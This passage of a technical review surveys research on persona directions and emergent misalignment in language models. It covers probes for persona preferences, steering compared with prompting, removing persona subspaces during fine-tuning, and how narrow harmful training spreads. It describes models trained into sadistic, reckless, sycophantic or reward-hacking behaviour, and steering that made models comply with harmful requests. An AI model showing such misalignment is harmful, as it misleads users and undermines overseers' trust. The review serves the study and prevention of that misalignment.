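Researchers can also test whether a tool that reads one persona's activations works on another's, instead of comparing directions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair the model chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which measures how much the model favours it. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt.

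Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's default assistant, and it predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. They then applied the probe to the same model under prompts for other personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. The probe had therefore detected something that changes with the persona. Across all pairs of the seven personas, the average correlation was about 0.44, and the researchers describe 0.4 to 0.7 as typical.

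Probes trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, even though a probe trained on one persona partly predicted the preferences of others. Both can be true because the correlation between two probes' predictions also depends on how much the activations vary in each direction. Suppose activations are uncorrelated along two axes, with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ have a cosine of −0.8, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.83. A low cosine between two probes is therefore poor evidence that they rely on different information.

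To test a persona trained into the weights, the team fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, with one pass through 1,485 examples. Half were sadistic answers, split evenly between those with the persona prompt and those without it. The rest were harmful medical and financial answers of the kind that cause emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs, refused 4% of the time, and stayed within about one percentage point of its original scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

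The assistant's probe almost completely failed on this model. Its predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Gilg and colleagues say the failure is consistent with fine-tuning having created a preference structure at least partly distinct from the assistant's.

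The comparison with prompted personas is imperfect. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from Gemma, while the sadist is a Qwen model nearly five times as large. The evil persona's 0.24 is also a fairer comparison for a sadist than the range for all personas. The team measured the sadist's activations with its persona prompt, so both the weights and the prompt differed from the assistant's. Testing the original Qwen model with the same prompt would isolate the effect of training.

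The sadist result is also hard to interpret because it lacks a baseline. For prompted personas, Gilg and colleagues judged the probe by how far its score exceeded the correlation between the two personas' utilities. For the sadist, they give only the raw correlations and say that its preferences across topics were the reverse of the assistant's. A probe score of −0.10 would be a considerable improvement if the sadist's and assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.5, but no improvement if that correlation were already −0.10.

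The same paper also contains a counterexample. A probe for the default Llama-3.1-8B assistant beat the baseline on all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into that model with LoRA, using the best layer for each character. One of these characters was malicious, and its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25 with the character's utilities. Training a persona into the weights therefore doesn't always stop a probe from working. The near-total failure occurred with one persona in one model, and could be due to the model's size, the training data or the persona itself.

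### Refusals and disclaimers

Prompted and fine-tuned versions of a trait may also differ in behaviour that a trait direction doesn't capture. For example, *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* associates prompting with refusals and disclaimers.

The paper used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia. Each scenario came with two healthy reactions and two unhealthy ones, and the model learned to output only the number of an unhealthy one. A control model learned to choose the healthy reactions. The models trained on unhealthy choices also completed open sentences such as "I feel" more negatively or suspiciously, which is good evidence that training changed more than the answer format.

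The evidence about prompting is weaker. The main numerical comparison is between a model trained on unhealthy choices and one trained on healthy choices, with no prompted model. The paper also measures the probabilities that models give to the listed answers on psychiatric questionnaires, but this leaves a model no way to refuse. The case that prompting causes more refusals than fine-tuning is therefore qualitative.

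Prompted and fine-tuned models might also refuse at different rates simply because an instruction to act paranoid is a request the model can refuse, whereas a model fine-tuned for paranoia receives only an ordinary question. The two could still represent paranoia in the same way. The trait direction wouldn't reveal the difference in refusals, because the extraction pipeline drops answers that don't show the trait, which would include most refusals.

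### What a single direction leaves out

A single direction captures only part of what a prompt does, so comparing fine-tuning with that direction isn't the same as comparing it with the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte measured what is missing by trying to replace prompts with steering. They tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination in three models and adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as those from the prompt. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100.

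| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Trained vector with a strength for each token, one layer | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with a strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
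| The prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The mean-difference vector, the standard trait direction, scored less than half as high as the prompt in every model. One reason is that a prompt affects some tokens far more than others. In Heyman and Vandeputte's examples of sycophancy, the effect was strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic.

Suppose a prompt shifts one token in four by 4 units and doesn't shift the others. The average shift is 1 unit, so adding the average to every token shifts the important one too little and the rest unnecessarily. Multiplying the average by four shifts the important token by the right amount, but also shifts the other three by 4 units each, which may make the answer incoherent. The mean-difference vector did score higher, between 46 and 75, when the team allowed less coherent answers.

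Their alternative calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\,z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and training chooses $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations resemble those under the prompt. Steering this way at one layer reached 78% to 86% of the prompt's score. Only steering at every layer matched the prompt, and in that case vectors of constant strength did about as well as those of variable strength. The mean-difference vector therefore lacks something besides variable strength. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that a model can redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

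Variable strength can also be useful in a much simpler form. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a method from Lu and colleagues that steers only when an activation's projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold, adding just enough of that direction to bring the projection back to the threshold. The method reduced harmful outputs with little loss of capability, which suggests that one direction can be enough to keep a model in its usual role, even if it can't reproduce everything a prompt does.

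Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's effect on the activations. For sycophancy in the smaller Llama model, steering at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. Steering every layer with variable strength gave the closest match. From layer 10 onwards, it produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a second prompt that asked for sycophancy in different words did. Because two prompts for the same trait don't produce identical shifts, the similarity between them is a more realistic standard for fine-tuning than a cosine of 1.

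A single direction doesn't capture some instructions well. On formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, steering one layer of Phi-3-mini reached 62.8% accuracy when it was trained to reproduce the prompted model's answers, but only 29.3% when it was trained to reproduce that model's activations. The prompt itself reached 72.5%. Steering can therefore come fairly close to a prompt's behaviour without closely copying the prompt's effect on activations, and fine-tuning may do the same.

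Averages can also hide differences between a prompt and fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning shifted every token by 1 unit, and a prompt shifted one token in four by 4 units in the same direction. The average shifts would be identical, with a cosine of 1, although the two changes act on different tokens. Comparing the shifts token by token on the same answers would reveal the difference, but direct comparisons are scarce. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and few compare them with fine-tuning.

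## Removing or adding a prompt-derived direction during training

Removing a prompt-derived direction while a model trains can change what it learns from the same data. In the strongest experiment so far, removing a set of "reckless writer" directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning completely prevented emergent misalignment. But the model also did not give the bad financial advice it was trained on, so the directions may not be specific to broad misalignment.

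### Why intervene during training

A high cosine similarity between a prompt-derived direction and a fine-tuning shift shows that training moved the model in that direction, but the movement could be a side effect that doesn't contribute to the new behaviour. Removing the direction during training tests this, because the model then has to fit the data without it.

In the two-weight model, we again treat the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ as activations. Ordinary gradient descent on the example $(1,1)$ ends at the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. If we hold the first activation at zero throughout training, $w_1$ has no gradient and training ends at $(0,1)$. When we lift the restriction after training, the model still fits its training example, but it outputs 0 on the new input $(1,0)$ instead of 0.5. The first activation was useful for the task but not necessary, and removing it during training changed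 how the model generalised.

For emergent misalignment, the equivalent result would be a model that learns its narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned.

### A persona subspace from identical answers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further fine-tuning. The model wrote one answer to each question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference in activations comes from the description of the writer. The usual trait direction is less controlled because it comes from comparing different answers.

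Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and recorded the differences at 24 layers. The four strongest directions in each domain form a persona subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Across the six pairs of domains, the mean overlap between subspaces, measured as the average squared cosine of their principal angles, was 0.513. For random subspaces it would be $4/5120$, or about 0.0008.

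Exceeding chance is a low standard here, because subspaces from contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped across domains even more, at 0.801. A better check is to compare the persona and style directions directly, and they mostly differ. Only about 18% of the persona subspace shared by the four domains lay inside the shared style subspace, and about 10% lay inside the equivalent topic subspace.

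### Removing the subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf's interventions used up to four persona directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. While training the model on risky financial advice with LoRA, Nadaf subtracted every activation's component along these directions, as Soligo and colleagues did with a single direction in finished models. Nadaf then switched the removal off and tested the model on questions outside finance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

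| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove it from activations only after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Remove it from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Keep only that part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | – |

The zero in the first row comes from 2,100 answers across three training seeds. After a second pass through the data, misalignment was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the removal. It was also zero for a model trained on dangerous sports advice, and when Nadaf removed only directions perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. The last result matters because the persona subspace overlaps that axis, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the subspace might work by disrupting the model's assistant role.

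The random subspace is a weaker control than it looks. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space would hold about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona directions hold much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might therefore have a similar effect to removing the persona directions. Removing the style subspace would be a fairer comparison.

The more serious problem is the effect on the narrow task. The rate of bad advice within the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five percentage points of the ordinary model's. This measure uses the same alignment score as the misalignment rate, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. Removing the subspace may have blocked misalignment specifically, or it may have stopped the model from taking on any bad character, including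 the reckless financial adviser it was meant to become.

A third possibility is that the model learned the task in a form that works only while the subspace is missing. Suppose $w_1$ starts at −1 in the two-weight model. Training with the first activation held at zero again brings $w_2$ to 1, which fits the example. Once the restriction is lifted, the first weight contributes −1, and the model outputs 0 instead of 1 on its training example. All the rates for Nadaf's training-time removal come from tests with the removal switched off. Testing the model with the removal still on would show whether it had learned to give bad advice.

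Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, came closer to separating the narrow task from the broad effect. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and removed one direction from the later layers during training. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. They used only one training seed. The result supports the claim that training uses a persona direction, but it doesn't test whether a prompt can supply that direction, because they derived it from the misaligned and aligned responses of fine-tuned models.

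Nadaf worked alone and tested only one model. The judge was a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-72B, and its alignment scores took only about ten different values. The fall from 27.7% to zero is too large to be due to the judge's imprecision, but the smaller differences in the study are much less certain.

### Adding the direction to an untouched model

Nadaf also added the strongest persona direction to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning. The length of the added vector was a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer. Misalignment was 0.3% at a fraction of 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers in this range. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent.

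Adding the direction can therefore cause broad misalignment, at a higher rate than the fine-tuned model showed. But Nadaf derived the direction from prompts about dangerous and harmful guidance, so adding enough of it is likely to have this effect anyway. The removal experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning uses the direction.

A direction can also carry over between models. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it shows the direction doesn't depend on the fine-tuning run that supplied it.

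In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then steered the original model by adding three times the resulting shift to its activations. The steered model complied with harmful requests in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and in several categories it did so more often than the fine-tuned model. Shifts from fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice also made the original model less safe.

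This shows that the average shift contains something harmful beyond code, but not that it accounts for the fine-tuned model's behaviour, because the steering was three times as strong. The benchmarks also measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas the usual tests for emergent misalignment use harmless questions. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals, so a random vector of the same length is an important baseline for this kind of test.

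### Removing the direction after training

Removing Nadaf's persona subspace had much less effect once the model was misaligned. Removing it while the finished model generated answers eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the trained model may have other ways to express misalignment, or that removal at generation time may be a weaker intervention.

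Other attempts to correct a finished model with a single direction have also had partial success. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data and then steered it with an honesty direction from the original model. Misalignment fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one steering method and to 20.8% with another. Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from a model misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%.

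That direction came from the medical model's own responses. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead didn't help, which conflicts with Soligo and colleagues' finding that one vector could re-align models trained on several datasets. Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure similarity. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of 0.57 between the financial and sports models' persona directions, but it fell to 0.04 after they rescaled the activations to give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. A high cosine between two models' directions is therefore weak evidence that removing one model's direction will correct the other.

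### Why a direction can matter in activations but not in weights

Nadaf next tried to stop the weights from writing along the persona subspace. These runs trained LoRA only on the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of the attention layers and of the MLPs. At each step, the experiment removed part of the gradient for the LoRA factor $B$:

$$\nabla B \to (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B,$$

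where the columns of $U$ span the persona directions from all three layers. Misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the filter, and the model learned its narrow task about as well as before.

The filter failed because it restricts only what the trained matrices add directly to the persona directions. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $u$ for the persona and $v$ for something unrelated, and a later layer's frozen weights add $v$ to $u$. Training can make an earlier matrix write 1 to $v$, which then raises $u$ by 1. The filter allows this because the update has no component along $u$. Removing $u$ from the activations after the later layer would delete this increase, whichever matrix caused it.

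More generally, let $\Delta W$ be the update to an early matrix with input $x$, and let $M$ describe what the later layers do to its output. The change along $u$ is

$$u^\top M\,\Delta W\,x,$$

which can be large even if $u^\top \Delta W = 0$.

Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that such indirect routes exist. Nadaf edited six matrices in the original model so that they could no longer write to the persona subspace, then extracted the subspace again with the same prompts. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the old one, so other parts of the model were still writing to it. The edited model also began to favour misaligned answers at the same steering strength as the original.

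A comparison of weight updates could easily miss the persona directions. In published misaligned models, they made up about 0.3% of the squared length of the update, compared with about 0.2% expected for twelve random directions. But Drake and Eberstadt, using their response-derived direction, found that LoRA updates from insecure code were about 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona as random updates of the same size.

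Keeping only the persona part of the gradient still produced 11.5% misalignment, although the rate of bad financial advice fell to 0.507. Writing directly along the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, but training can also produce misalignment without it. Each result is compared with its own control, but the contrast between activations and weights is inexact because the activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiments trained only two.

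### The first gradient step

Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning begins to use the persona subspace at its very first step. The evidence is a measure of how strongly a model favours a misaligned answer $a^+$ over an aligned answer $a^-$ to the same question $q$:

$$\mathcal M(\theta) = \log p_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \log p_\theta(a^- \mid q).$$

The first step of Adam moves every weight by almost the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Nadaf calculated how quickly this step would change $\mathcal M$ for 75 groups of questions. In 69% of the groups, a step on insecure code would raise $\mathcal M$ more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. The average difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps shared.

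The first-step calculation also predicted the later change in $\mathcal M$ for each group, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was present by step 20 and stayed about the same through the final step, 375.

The forecast is weak evidence about misalignment in particular. It mostly identifies questions on which almost any training would change the model's preference, and the calculation for one dataset predicted the other's results nearly as well. A first training step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. The calculation also doesn't involve the persona subspace, so it can't show that training starts by using that subspace.

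The difference between the two framings also didn't appear in the models' answers after training. The judge found misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the models trained on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% from those trained on the educational version. In the original emergent misalignment experiments, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often than the educational ones.

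### Is the loss flat in the misaligned direction?

If the original model's loss were flat in the directions that lead to misalignment, training could drift along them at almost no cost. Nadaf tested this by moving the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence as the loss. For small movements,

$$L(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^\beta.$$

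An ordinary minimum has $\beta = 2$, so doubling the distance multiplies the loss by 4. In an unusually flat direction with $\beta = 4$, the loss would start much lower, but doubling the distance would multiply it by 16.

The test used eight directions in weight space, taken from the updates of three published misaligned models. The median $\beta$ was 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions, so the eight directions showed no sign of unusual flatness. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of the random ones. Chen and colleagues similarly found that basins can be much narrower in the directions training takes than in random ones.

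Nadaf didn't test directions from harmless fine-tuning, so high curvature may be common to all fine-tuning directions. The result also doesn't describe the prompt-derived subspace, because the eight directions came from models that were already misaligned. Nobody has measured how these directions relate to the persona directions in the activations.

### Steering away can make misalignment worse

Pushing activations away from a persona during training can have the opposite effect from removing the persona. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three training seeds. With random directions of the same length, it was 15.5% to 19.4%. Nadaf reports an increase from 24% to 51% on a single seed,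 which matches the first of the three seeds.

Their explanation is that training compensates for the push. In the two-weight model, suppose we subtract 1 from the first activation throughout training. To output 1 on the example $(1,1)$, the weights must now satisfy $w_1 + w_2 - 1 = 1$, and gradient descent ends at $(1,1)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Once we stop subtracting, the output on the new input $(1,0)$ is 1, compared with 0.5 after ordinary training.

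Adding 1 during training has the reverse effect. The model already outputs the right answer, so the weights stay at zero and it learns nothing. This is the logic behind the preventive steering in *Persona Vectors*. It may also explain why steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering in a random direction. If training compensates for steering, a push towards the persona should leave the model with less to learn. Drake and Eberstadt instead take the null result as evidence that movement along a single direction can't install broad misalignment.

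Unlike steering, removal sets the persona component to zero whatever the weights do, so making the component larger can't compensate. Nadaf concludes that the choice between removal and steering explains the opposite results, and cites the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% as a case where removal worked with the same medical data and full fine-tuning. However, Drake and Eberstadt describe that experiment as an intervention on an already misaligned model, so its timing differed too, as did the model size. Removing the direction while the smaller model trains on medical advice would test Nadaf's explanation directly.

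### The same data can use the persona or avoid it

Whether training shifts a model along the persona direction can depend on which weights are trainable. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA produced 3.4% misalignment and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%. The cosine between the fine-tuning shift and the persona direction was 0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, 0.05 for LoRA at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

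Full fine-tuning produced little misalignment at every learning rate tested, so a different learning rate doesn't explain the result. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona by a similar amount, so that movement wasn't specific to insecure code.

They propose that LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate solution for insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. To test this, they measured how the loss on insecure code changed as they pushed the activations towards the persona. Before training, the slope was −0.52, so the push lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero, as if the persona were no longer needed. But the slope for secure code before training was −0.37, which suggests that much of the benefit is unrelated to the code being insecure.

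The effect of capacity also depends on the training data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the solution to this task lies closer to broad misalignment, so extra capacity doesn't help training avoid misalignment. The effect also varies between models. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment from insecure code at any LoRA rank, while other researchers found that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

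## Behavioural tests: can training be made to find a different solution?

Developers can teach a model a narrow behaviour and limit how far it spreads by penalising changes elsewhere, training only the last few layers, or changing the prompt that accompanies the training data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule seems to have little effect. Behavioural tests can therefore show that two training routes led to different solutions, but matching scores on a fixed set of questions are much weaker evidence that the solutions are the same.

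### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on narrow harmful data made every model they tested broadly misaligned, also trained a model to be misaligned only in the narrow domain. They used KL regularisation, which penalises a model for moving its predictions away from those of the original model. A loss of this kind has the form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{narrow}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Big\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\Big),$$

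where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the inputs $x$ come from outside the training domain, the model can change its answers on the trained topic but pays for changing them elsewhere.

Because a narrow solution exists, a model can learn from the harmful data without becoming broadly misaligned. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* summarises the comparison as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

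The two-weight model shows how a narrow solution can be less efficient. Ordinary gradient descent on the example $(1,1)$ ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and changes the output on $(1,0)$ from 0 to 0.5. If we penalise any change on $(1,0)$, the only weights with zero loss are $(0,1)$. They fit the training example equally well, but the update has length 1 instead of 0.71. Training that favours short updates would therefore reach the broader solution, $(0.5, 0.5)$, unless something prevented it.

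Training doesn't lead to the broad solution on every dataset. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment, even without such a penalty.

### Changing only the learning-rate schedule

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested a milder intervention, changing only the learning rate schedule and keeping the data and loss the same. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, in others it fell and then restarted from a high value, and in others it cycled up and down. Raising the learning rate can move a model from one minimum to another, so the runs with restarts or cycles had some chance of finding different solutions.

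A run that learns little from the bad advice will probably stay better aligned for that reason alone. The team therefore looked for runs that had fitted the data better than another run and were still better aligned. Their Max Score Difference is the largest such advantage:

$$\max_{A,B\,:\,L_A < L_B} \big(S_A - S_B\big),$$

where $L$ is a run's training loss and $S$ is its average score from a judge model, from 0 to 100. They used one score for alignment with human values and another for harmlessness.

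| Test questions | Number | Max Score Difference, alignment | Max Score Difference, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Harmfulness benchmark, subset | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness benchmark, all questions | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions, small sample | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions, larger sample | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

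Some runs seem to have found a much better solution when tested on only 24 questions, but the advantage almost disappears on the larger sets. The measure picks out the largest of many noisy differences, so it tends to be too high when there are few questions. On the 320 harmfulness questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so most of the variation between runs reflects how well they fitted the bad advice.

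The team cautions that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. They didn't measure loss barriers between the runs, which could have helped distinguish these possibilities. The schedules may also have been too similar for a strong test. Cyclic runs with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and the other runs' curves eventually converged.

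The Max Score Difference can also miss a narrow solution that is harder to learn. It excludes any well-aligned run whose training loss is even slightly higher than that of every badly aligned run, and such a solution might well have a slightly higher loss.

The starting model also affects where misalignment appears. Before fine-tuning, the team recorded the activations that each test question produced and measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions. They used these measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer would be. The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation across questions, and worked about equally well with activations from the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one. Some of this predictive power may come from the question's topic, since a dangerous topic gives a model more opportunity to do harm. The result helps predict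 which questions will draw out harmful answers, but it does not show whether training could have found a different solution.

Test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training questions also shifted more similarly during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. Awasthi and colleagues' theory of spillover suggests a similar relationship, although it concerns overlap between Jacobians, not activations.

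### One line for many training settings

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether a behaviour's rate on the training topic predicts its rate on other topics. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on topics such as cooking and DIY. In other runs, they trained the models to be sycophantic about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million and, for some models, also varied the LoRA rank, the amount of data and other settings.

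The two rates were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the training topic, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another topic, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The transformation stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions on the training topic would do so for 69% of questions on the other topic, and one at 98% would reach 85%.

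With all layers trainable, a single line for all five models explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison. Some of this fit is expected, because a tiny learning rate leaves the rates for both topics low and a larger one can raise both. More interestingly, different models fall near the same line.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for each. In 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the fifth model's own average. The line is useful for prediction but does not fit every model equally well. The slope from sports to medicine was only 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

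Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning hardly changed the slopes, and neither did changing the amount of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 in either comparison. These settings had more effect on how strongly the model learned the behaviour than on how far the behaviour spread at a given strength.

This seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that LoRA rank strongly affected misalignment from insecure code. The training data may explain the difference, because Mukherjee and colleagues used only bad advice, not code, in their unsafe runs.

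### Training only a few layers

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope by training only three consecutive layers and freezing the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope was lower when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three, in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

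A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread to other topics at every rate, because the lines can also have different intercepts. The team therefore paired runs whose rates of unsafe answers on the training topic were within two percentage points. In pairs where both rates were at least 50%, the run that had trained the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers on other topics in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. This is strong evidence that two routes can match on the trained behaviour and still generalise very differently.

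The difference was much smaller for weakly trained models. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the median difference was 2 points. Most of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B, and each pair could be compared on several topics, so the comparisons aren't independent.

Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the team trained. They suggest that it generalises so easily that a new topic is no different from the training topic. But depth affected results on SQuAD, the reading test, as well as unsafe advice. When the team trained earlier layers, scores on questions from other sources or in other languages rose more steeply with scores on the original questions. Training the last layers may therefore limit generalisation for several kinds of learning, including kinds that a developer wants to spread.

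The reason is unclear. Certain layers may be better suited to implementing broad traits, but steering with an unsafe direction was most effective in the middle layers, and the slope under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a direction most easily produces a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to where training will make it spread.

### Training in one context and testing in another

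A behaviour can also spread from one context to another, such as from conversations with a particular system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) to conversations without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, as well as local personas that particular prompts bring out. In their account, training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training in a more distant context mainly changes a local persona.

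They measured how narrowly a behaviour stayed in its training context as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{trained}} - \bar r_{\text{other}},$$

where $r_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of the behaviour under the system prompt used in training and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under other prompts that don't request the behaviour. They trained four behaviours into Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under 15 different prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

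Before training, Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and calculated the cosine distance between that average and the one with no added prompt. Prompts further from this default led to narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The correlation varied between behaviours, and they recommend using distance only to rank contexts.

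This correlation could arise without a hierarchy of personas. An unusual prompt may be easier for the model to tell apart from other prompts, which would make it easier to learn a behaviour that depends on that prompt.

The team first tested their account by changing the distance. They trained Qwen3-4B under a "playful mentor" prompt to reproduce the answers it would give with no prompt, and then trained the target behaviours under the same mentor prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

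Copying the answers of other personas, such as an angel or an amnesiac, usually had a smaller effect. This supports the idea that the default persona has a special role. However, copying the default answers may also have taught the model to ignore the mentor prompt, and that alone could make any later behaviour spread.

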